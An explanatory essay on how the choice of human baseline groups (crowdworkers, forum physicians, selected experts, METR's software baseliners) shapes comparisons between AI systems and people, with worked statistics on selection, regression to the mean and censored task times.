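In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used crowdworkers to test COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. American courts use such estimates in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reanalyzes the data and describes the design. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from a set of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida. Mechanical Turk workers read a short description of each defendant, with age, sex, current charge and past offences, and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. Each worker judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and a second wave did the same with the defendant's race added to the description.

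Individual workers were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The median worker scored 64%, and the majority vote of 20 workers was right 67% of the time. A news story in the AI Incident Database mistakenly reported 67% as the median worker's score and described the participants, who were volunteers, as "random workers".

Voting helped much less than it would have if the workers had made their mistakes independently. Twenty independent people who were each right 62% of the time would have reached about 86%. The crowd gained only 5 points, presumably because most workers misjudged the same defendants.

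Bansak reports that individual scores ranged from 38% to 80%, and warns against relying on any one person. But with 50 predictions each, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 7 points. Among 400 equally skilled workers, we'd expect the worst to score around 41% and the best around 83%. So there may have been few real differences in skill, and a qualification test would have added little to the human score. (In the formula for screening, r would have been close to zero.)

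Crowdworkers were a fair choice for supporting the claim that untrained people given a few relevant facts can do about as well as COMPAS. But Dressel and Farid also concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction", which is a claim about courts. Without COMPAS, a judge would make the prediction from a thick file and a hearing, and might never learn whether it was right. The crowdworkers fail the study-base check for that comparison because none of them would have been making the prediction in court.

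Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020. They also recruited from Mechanical Turk, so their study tests the effect of the experimental conditions but not of the choice of people. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 participants, whom they randomly assigned to get feedback or not. With the original data and feedback, the result was nearly the same as before, with 64% accuracy for the workers and 65% for COMPAS. Without feedback, the workers' accuracy fell only to 62%.

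Their other data sets gave different results. When workers had to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for workers with feedback and 60% for workers without it. COMPAS's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also be right 89% of the time. The workers overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly stated the 11% rate.

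Lin and colleagues also measured how well people ranked defendants by risk. In one data set, when participants had a fuller description and no feedback, the half they thought riskiest contained 58% of those who reoffended. A random half would contain 50%. The figure was 74% for an established scoring tool and 80% for a statistical model that Lin and colleagues built.

Neither experiment included judges. Lin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which risk tools outperformed judges and correctional officers, so it seems unlikely that using judges would have reversed the result. But the crowdworkers' scores can't show whether judges would have done better, because there is no single crowdworker score to compare judges with. Feedback alone changed the crowdworkers' accuracy by 23 points in one data set and by 2 in another.

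### The doctors who answer questions on Reddit

A sample of real professionals can still be a convenience sample. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Each question had an answer from October 2022 by a physician whose credentials the moderators had checked. The researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three members of a team of five health professionals, all five co-authors of the study, read each pair of answers without knowing which was which.

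The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, but only 4.6% of the physicians'. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words, and ChatGPT's averaged 211. One person was afraid of going blind after splashing bleach in an eye. The physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's three-paragraph answer.

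The study's title compares a chatbot with "physician" responses, but those physicians were answering strangers online rather than their own patients, and nobody paid them to be thorough or kind. This probably made their responses look worse than those of physicians in a clinic would. But doctors who volunteer may enjoy explaining things more than most, and a busy doctor answering patients' messages at the end of a shift may write just as little.

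Later studies only partly help. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample as judges, who also rated the chatbot higher for empathy and quality. The original result is therefore unlikely to have come from the tastes of five co-authors, but the physicians' answers still came from an online forum. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about drug treatment, physicians clearly beat ChatGPT, whose answers contained factual errors 3 to 8 times as often. But the questions in that study came from health professionals and were more complex than a typical Reddit post. Because both the doctors and the questions had changed, we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the doctors.

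*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* took 50 more questions from the same forum in June 2025 to test a scoring sheet for medical AI. It used the physicians' replies only as examples of what is publicly available, not as a benchmark of physician performance, which is a sensible use of such data. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a current model might well beat physicians in a clinic too, but comparing it with Reddit volunteers wouldn't show that.

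### Telling AI text from human text

Human performance can range from chance to near-perfect depending on who is recruited. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to tell human-written articles from AI-generated ones. They recruited through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and paid $2 per article. They required a paragraph of explanation for every judgement, partly to make sure people read the text.

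Russell and colleagues began by asking five people of varied backgrounds to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by a human or by AI. GPT-4o had written half of them. Four of the five people rarely or never used chatbots for writing, and they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with a background similar to the fifth person's, and all four did well on the same articles.

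| | Four people who rarely or never wrote with chatbots | Five frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles correctly identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | about 52% | 3–4% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

(The small ranges are there because the paper's text and table differ slightly.)

Across the two kinds of article, the frequent users were right about 95% of the time on average and the others about 52%. If one adult in ten were a frequent user, and these two groups were typical, the average adult would score about 56%. Detection software that was 80% accurate would then be far better than people in general but far worse than people who often write with chatbots. The low scorers were also nearly as confident as the high scorers, so asking recruits how good they are wouldn't have separated the two groups.

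Russell and colleagues chose the first frequent user as a model for recruiting the others because of a high score, and some of that could have been luck. The other four are better evidence, because the researchers chose them for their background before seeing their scores. But four is a small sample, and these people may differ from the less frequent users in more than their use of chatbots. Editors and copywriters, for example, probably read more closely than most of us.

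The five then judged 240 new articles, including some by other models and some that the researchers had disguised. Their majority vote got only 1 of all 300 articles wrong, better than almost every automatic detector in the study. But one of the five identified only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those that o1-pro had rewritten to sound more human. Russell and colleagues fairly describe the five, who aren't a representative sample of readers, as a view of the upper bound for people without special training.

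### A filtered crowd in 2026

Researchers still use crowdsourced baselines, but they screen workers more carefully. *GAIN* tests how language models behave when a company rule conflicts with a business goal. For example, a customer has broken a new product and the warranty doesn't cover it. The model can follow the rule, break it or pass the decision to a superior. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) wrote 1,200 of these scenarios in Japanese with the help of an AI model and had seven crowdworkers answer each one, for a total of 8,400 decisions. Workers had to be at least 23 and have work experience, and the study excluded students and full-time homemakers. It also excluded everyone who failed the attention checks, but doesn't report how many there were.

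In scenarios with no added pressure, people followed the rule 71.8% of the time and broke it 10.9% of the time. When breaking it would earn them a bonus or a promotion, they broke it 20.1% of the time. Leading models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 almost never broke it under the same pressure.

This baseline measures what people choose to do, so selection could bias it through differences in obedience but not in ability. The attention checks were dummy scenarios that told workers which option to pick, and workers who picked another were removed. Most of them probably weren't reading, but removing people for not following instructions is risky in a study of how often people follow rules. If people who fail these checks are also more likely to break the rule, people in general would break it more than 10.9% of the time. Platform ratings could have a similar effect, since workers who ignore requirements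 tend to lose their good ratings.

The workers also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.11. Kawarada and colleagues take this as a sign that the dilemmas have no single right answer, so they compare the whole spread of choices instead of scoring anyone as correct. This makes the choice of people more important, because a different group could have a different spread. The researchers acknowledge that finance experts or senior managers facing real consequences might decide differently, and that the results might not apply to other business cultures.

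### When crowdworkers are good enough

The main argument for crowdworkers is that they make large studies affordable. Lin and colleagues paid each participant $1 plus a bonus of up to $5, so 645 people cost at most about $3,900 before platform fees. That was enough people to compare twelve combinations of data, feedback and information, which would have been impossible with a handful of judges. Russell and colleagues spent $865 on each of their five frequent users, and say they didn't hire more because of the cost.

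Crowdworkers are also adequate for tasks that most adults can do. When nearly everyone succeeds, people's scores hardly vary, and in Meng's formula the bias shrinks as the standard deviation does. On WNLI, a GLUE test that requires common sense to work out what a sentence implies, Nangia and Bowman's workers got 95.9% right. Better-chosen people could have scored at most 4.1 points higher, and the workers were about 31 points ahead of BERT.

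A human baseline that is probably too low can still support the claim that humans are ahead of a system. If ordinary crowdworkers beat the system at judging grammar, linguists presumably beat it by more. But a system that beats crowdworkers hasn't necessarily overtaken people who know the subject, and with current models the dispute is usually about whether it has.

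## What does it mean to beat a group of selected experts?

Researchers can test whether a system has overtaken people who know the subject by recruiting people who are clearly better than average. They might invite tournament winners, hire professionals with long records of success, or compare the system with whoever scored highest. These methods all produce a baseline that overestimates how well ordinary people or ordinary professionals would do. That can be an advantage, because a system that beats an inflated baseline would presumably beat the correct one too.

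### The best of how many?

A claim about "the best human" depends on how many humans took the test. Suppose scores are normally distributed with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected top score in a random group is then as follows.

| People tested | Standard deviations above average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.6 |
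| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.1 |

The figure for two people is easy to derive. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size (ignoring the sign) is √2 × √(2/π). Half of that is 1/√π, or 0.56. For a group of k people, the formula is

expected best = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k − 1) dx

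where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the share of people who score below x. The factor Φ(x)^(k − 1) is the probability that the other k − 1 people all score lower.

A model that scored 70 would usually beat the better of two people but more often than not lose to the best of five. The same arithmetic applies to several attempts by one person or one model, using the standard deviation of that person's or model's scores across attempts. If each person gets one attempt and the model's developer reports the best of ten runs, the model gains 1.54 of its own standard deviations.

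Comparisons with the best human can also make a system look weaker than it is. Carnegie Mellon University reports that GPT-5.2's reviews of scientific papers matched or exceeded those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. A model exactly as good as each of k human reviewers would come first with a probability of only 1/(k + 1), or 25% if each paper had three human reviewers. A result of 48.6% would then suggest that the model was better than a typical reviewer, not roughly equal to one, although the figure also counts ties in the model's favour.

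### Why winners need a fresh test

The top score in a group usually owes something to luck. On a second test, the winner will probably score closer to the average, which is called regression to the mean. How much closer depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

expected true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

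In the example, the best of ten people scored 75.4, or 1.54 standard deviations above average. If the test's reliability is 0.5, we should expect this person's true ability to be 0.77 standard deviations above average, or a score of 67.7. A model whose true score was 70 would fall below the winner's recorded score but would probably outscore the winner if both took the test again.

A reliability of 0.5 isn't unusually low for written work. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58. That figure reflects only disagreement between graders. Luck in which questions came up would lower it further. At the other extreme, luck alone could explain the spread in scores among the crowdworkers who predicted reoffending, so the best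 of them, who scored 80%, would probably have scored near the average of 62% on new defendants.

The remedy is to choose the winners with one test and measure them with another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in their study of political persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

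Before the main study, 1,154 crowdworkers competed in a four-round persuasion tournament, averaging about eight conversations each. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth back, and 87 of them took part in the main study, where they tried to persuade people in new conversations.

A rough calculation shows why the tournament scores alone would have been misleading. Suppose persuaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, while chance gives the result of a single conversation a standard deviation of 16. Over eight conversations, the chance part of a persuader's average would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so only 11% of the variation between entrants would reflect skill. The top tenth would appear to be about 10.5 points better than average when they were really only 1.2 points better. (In a real tournament, those who advance have more conversations, which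 helps.)

These are the results for all the human groups in the study, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion-level debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

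The tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random crowdworkers, so they probably had some real skill. But they also earned £24 an hour instead of £12, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and had about three hours of practice in the tournament, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

The AI beat every group on average, and the researchers also looked for individuals who might rival it. They adjusted each person's result towards the group's average to allow for regression to the mean. None of the 318 estimates for 275 people reached the AI's 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9. This doesn't rule out an exceptional persuader, but under the study's model, a new tournament winner would have at most a 0.09% chance (about one in 1,100) of being better than the AI.

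Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

### What a win implies about everyone else

If a selected group is at least as good as typical practitioners, a system that beats the group must also beat the typical practitioner. A system that loses to the group could still be better than most people in the profession. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues mention an earlier AI system that couldn't match professional debaters. That result didn't show whether the system could argue better than an ordinary person.

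King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, deliberately used a high baseline. Peer reviewers are researchers, usually unpaid, who help a journal decide whether to publish a colleague's paper and help the author improve it. The study used reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on drafts before journal submission. Specialists in each field choose the reviewers, who are well paid and know that good work is likely to bring another invitation.

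The study included every eligible submission to the service, which came to 124 papers and 134 human reviews. It selected the reviewers and their working conditions but didn't pick the best reviews, so selection didn't inflate the human results with luck that would disappear on a second test. Among the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer, but former journal editors also told the researchers that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

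Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 judged which review in each pair was better. When GPT-5.5 could also read the paper, it preferred the AI's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). An AI judge may favour AI writing, so three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that AI had written one review in each. They preferred the AI's review in 26 of 30 judgements (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). Ten pairs is a small sample, but the AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

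Turner cites journal editor Paul Bloom's argument that AI's real competitor is the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and working for free. If Claude's reviews are better than rapidPeer's, they probably beat the median reviewer's by even more.

Direct comparisons with ordinary reviewers are less clear. King and Worthington describe two from 2026. In one, on 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The first result doesn't contradict the argument that an AI system that beats selected reviewers would also beat typical ones, because that argument only works when the AI system, the task and the way of judging stay the same. The *BMJ Open* study tested a different system and judged the reviews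 differently.

The task also matters because RapidPeer asks its reviewers to help the author, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Its reviewers are therefore a high baseline for constructive advice, but not necessarily for deciding what to publish. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers.

### Skilled at what?

If researchers select people for one skill and test them on another, the group's expected advantage is smaller:

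expected advantage on the test = r × advantage in the selected skill

Both advantages are in standard deviations from the average, and r is the correlation between the two skills. Suppose a group of public speakers is 2 standard deviations above average at speaking. If speaking and writing have a correlation of 0.2, the group would be only 0.4 standard deviations above average at writing. With a negative correlation, it would be below average, and a win over it would no longer imply a win over typical people. (Regression to the mean follows the same formula, with r as the correlation between one attempt at a test and the next.)

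The persuasion study's tournament closely matched the main experiment, using the same task and website. The debaters were a looser match. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions, but debaters usually speak aloud to judges instead of typing to a stranger who can change the subject. They did slightly better than the tournament winners, though the confidence intervals overlap. They had also voted on which policies the study would cover and had about eight hours of paid research time, so we can't attribute the difference to debating skill.

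The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour in the study but were no more persuasive than the tournament winners. Perhaps their experience, presumably mostly in person, helps little when arguing about policy by text. If so, the AI's win over them is weaker evidence that it would beat canvassers at their usual work.

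In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the canvassers' task was closer to their usual work, although they still had to type. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 over seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

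Writing speed may have mattered a great deal, and the debaters were not selected for it. They averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Across the human and AI groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate.

To see whether training would help, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But in a direct before-and-after comparison, their persuasion rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

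Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed made much more difference, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage over expert debaters therefore seems to come from how much it can write, rather than from making better use of each sentence. A campaign choosing between staff and AI for text conversations would still get the full advantage, since it has no reason to slow the AI down. The result is less informative about spoken debate. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

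Law professors are also a highly selected group, so the same question applies to the Stanford study in which they preferred the AI's answers about contract law 75% of the time. Reuters' *AI “beats” law professors in Stanford tutoring study* reports that the sixteen professors came from 14 law schools. They wrote the questions themselves, modelling them on those first-year students bring to office hours. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), the professors judged 3.5% of the AI's answers potentially harmful to students, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

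The professors teach the subject and wrote the questions themselves, which should, if anything, have helped them. So the study supports the claim that AI can write better short answers than typical contracts professors, and probably better ones than the classmates a student might otherwise ask. But law schools presumably hire professors for their research as well as their teaching, and these sixteen weren't selected for how clearly they explain things, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat the best teachers. The study also didn't test what a professor can do in a real office hour, such as asking the student what they have misunderstood. And because the nearly 3,000 comparisons came from only 16 professors and 40 questions, they are less precise than 3,000 independent judgements would be.

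### Selecting the bots as well

Researchers can select both the best people and the best AI systems. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

On a yes-or-no question, the score depends on the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

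score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave the right answer a probability of 50%, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots gave it 49.9%. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −6.5 to 6. The teams were very close in this sample, but either could be somewhat better. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03, equivalent to giving 41% where the professionals gave 50%.

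Metaculus chooses the professionals for their forecasting records and for how clearly they explain their reasoning, so the selection criteria are closely related to the skill being tested. Since the best bots roughly tied with them, those bots are probably well ahead of most human forecasters.

Selection of the bots made a large difference too. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots instead of the best ten, their score fell to −12.08. The same professionals who nearly tied with the best ten clearly beat the full group. The result for the best ten is more relevant to someone who can check the bots' records and choose the best. A bot picked at random would probably do worse than even the full group's score suggests, because combining forecasts tends to cancel out individual errors.

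A team of top bots must also be tested on new questions, for the same reason as the tournament winners. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus chose its ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals hadn't been asked. It then compared the bots with the professionals on different questions, so luck in the first set didn't carry over into the comparison.

The individual rankings were less close than the team result. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The professionals' sweep of the top four places is more impressive because the 274 bots had far more chances to produce a lucky high score.

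Comparisons are harder to interpret when only one side combines the answers of several members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done better than others in forecasting tournaments. A reader objected to an earlier comparison by the institute because it set a single model's forecast against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median of a crowd usually beats most of its members, so a model could lose to it and still beat most of the individual superforecasters. Metaculus's main comparison avoids this problem by combining ten forecasters on each side.

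## What happens when only successful human attempts are counted?

Human baselines can also measure time. METR, a research nonprofit, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, called the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

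The measured human times come only from people who finished the task. If someone works for six hours and gives up, that attempt doesn't affect the task's official length. Leaving out the failures makes humans look faster than they are, just as it inflates their test scores. It also makes the tasks look shorter, so a model that completes them gets less credit.

### From human times to a time horizon

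Kwa and colleagues had each model attempt 170 tasks, about eight times each. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

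The models' horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% would complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks and about 20% of ten-hour tasks.

The human attempts enter the formula only through t, the geometric mean of the successful times. For three times, this is the cube root of their product. Kwa and colleagues chose it because people's times were roughly lognormal (their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve) and because it predicted the models' results better than the ordinary mean did.

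The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every human time doubled, every model's horizon would double too, even though the models' performance had not changed.

### Who the baseliners were and what was dropped

Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR used 97 of these problems, ranging in length from one minute to 30 hours. The baseliners were professionals in these fields with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI systems while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating.

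Kwa and colleagues counted 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on the HCAST tasks, or 62%. They dropped the failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. On the longer tasks, the baseliners' success rate was often below 50%.

Baseliners' pay affected these numbers. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Someone who was stuck could therefore expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to another task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that most baseliners effectively had to stop after eight hours.

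METR discarded fewer attempts at the other tasks. Its employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that took under a minute, such as choosing which file probably contains a password. On seven machine-learning research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR rated those tasks at eight hours and used the humans' average score as the models' pass mark, so it didn't need to discard low-scoring attempts.

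Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the failures. First, they would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. Second, many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

They also acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look too short and so understates what models can do. The bias is worse if people failed for reasons that would also affect a model. Some tasks require guessing, for example, and the people who finish those quickly may just be the ones who guessed right.

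### An example of censoring

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they don't know how much longer those patients will live. Statisticians call a duration censored when observation stops before the duration ends, so that only a minimum is known.

Suppose five people attempt a task. Three succeed after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 6 and 8 hours. The mean of the successful times is 3 hours. But the two who gave up had worked for at least twice that long, so 3 hours is a poor estimate of how long the task takes people like these.

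A simple way to include the failures is to assume that anyone still working always has the same chance of finishing in the next minute. This is called an exponential model. If λ is the rate of finishing per hour, the probability density for someone who finishes after t hours is λe^(−λt). The probability that someone hasn't finished after c hours is e^(−λc). Multiplying the terms for all five people gives

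L(λ) = λ³ × e^(−λ(2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 8)) = λ³ × e^(−23λ)

This is largest when 3/λ = 23, so the estimated mean time, 1/λ, is 23/3, or about 7.7 hours. That is the total hours worked across all attempts divided by the number of successes.

Part of the jump from 3 to 7.7 hours comes from the exponential model, which assumes that a few people would take a very long time. A lognormal model, which is closer to METR's data, gives a geometric mean of about 5 hours for the same five attempts, compared with 2.9 hours for the three successes alone. Under both models, counting only the successes makes the task look much too short, but five attempts are too few to determine by how much.

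A time limit makes the problem worse for long tasks. Suppose times follow the exponential model and everyone has to stop after eight hours. This table shows what we would record if we counted only successes.

| True mean time | People who finish within 8 hours | Mean time of those who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
| 5 hours | 80% | 3.0 hours |
| 10 hours | 55% | 3.5 hours |
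| 20 hours | 33% | 3.7 hours |
| 40 hours | 18% | 3.9 hours |

When only successful attempts are counted, a 40-hour task looks only slightly longer than a 10-hour one. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a similar example, in which a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would have about the same measured length as one that takes anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, because only the quick attempts at either would count.

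### When counting the failures goes wrong

The correction assumes that someone who stops after six hours had the same prospects as anyone else still working at that point. An attempt cut short by a fire alarm fits this assumption, since the alarm goes off regardless of how much work is left. Such attempts belong in the calculation, because longer attempts are more likely to be interrupted and dropping them would bias the result. Interruptions are therefore a weak reason for METR to leave attempts out.

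Lack of expertise is a better reason to exclude failed attempts. Suppose the two people who gave up were web developers who had been given a cryptography task by mistake and would never have finished it. Their 14 hours would have nothing to do with how long the task takes a cryptographer. The right figure might well be 3 hours, and 7.7 hours would be more than double that.

The correction can also be too small. If people tend to quit when they realise they are far from a solution, the people who quit would have needed more time than those still working. METR's pay scheme encouraged this kind of quitting. Without knowing why each person stopped, we can't tell whether counting the failures would make the estimated human time too long or leave it too short.

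### The baseliners' own time horizon

METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners using the method used to score models, which counts failures, and got about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected about 8 hours, since they were paying people to spend up to that long on a task. They consider 1.5 hours artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme.

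That explanation is plausible, although they don't say how many failures it accounts for. Better incentives would presumably have raised the figure. Even so, the result changes how we should read a model's horizon, because a "two-hour task" is one that took two hours for the people who finished it, and many others may have failed. A model that succeeds at half of such tasks isn't necessarily less reliable than the baseliners. By this measure, o3's horizon of 110 minutes was already longer than the baseliners' own.

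### Contractors and maintainers

Human time also depends on how well people know the code. METR recorded how long the maintainers of one of its own software projects took to complete five issues (requests to fix or change something). It also gave some of the issues to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long.

That range comes from only four comparisons. One of them covers half of an issue that METR had split in two.

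| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The contractor's work on issue 8 still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. The 113 minutes is therefore a censored time, shorter than an acceptable fix would have taken, so the true ratio for that issue was higher.

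The models' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Issue 11, which required writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed at it in all of about 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but less so for a 90-minute one.

"Human time" therefore means the time of someone new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current results, recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. If a system would replace a maintainer, the comparison should use the maintainer's time. At the ratios METR found, two hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

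But those ratios may not apply to longer tasks. In all four comparisons, the contractor needed about 60 to 90 minutes more than the maintainer, perhaps mainly to learn how the code worked. If that extra time stayed the same, a job that took a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor only about 15% longer. The extra time would probably grow somewhat for larger jobs, and METR has no contractor time for the one issue that took a maintainer nearly four hours. HCAST tasks also need less background knowledge than these issues did, so the gap should be smaller on them.

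Skill has the opposite effect and shortens the measured times. Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners are much better than the average software engineer. An ordinary engineer who already knew the project might therefore be faster or slower than a METR baseliner who didn't.

### Long tasks that nobody finished

Some tasks have no successful attempts, either because nobody tried them under test conditions or because everyone who tried failed. For these, METR has to estimate how long a human would take. The original study did this for 21 of its tasks.

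In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the original 14. Cost is one reason for the shortage. In a reply to the HCAST contributor, one of the study's researchers said METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselines.

The contributor distrusts the estimates more than the measured times. Nobody had completed the contributor's own task under test conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester. The contributor had recruited that tester, and both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor is confident that both were honest but is still uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

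In a March 2026 note, METR measured how noisy the human times are. About 80% of individual successful attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which METR defined as the geometric mean of the successful times. About 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are therefore probably shorter than listed, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. A model that completes a ten-hour task listed at 20 hours gets too much credit.

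To estimate how much this matters, the note added more noise to the human times, recalculated the horizons, and extended the trend backwards to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to between 7 and 9 hours, a drop of roughly 25–40%. The note warns that the method is very uncertain and that the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Capping all human times at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

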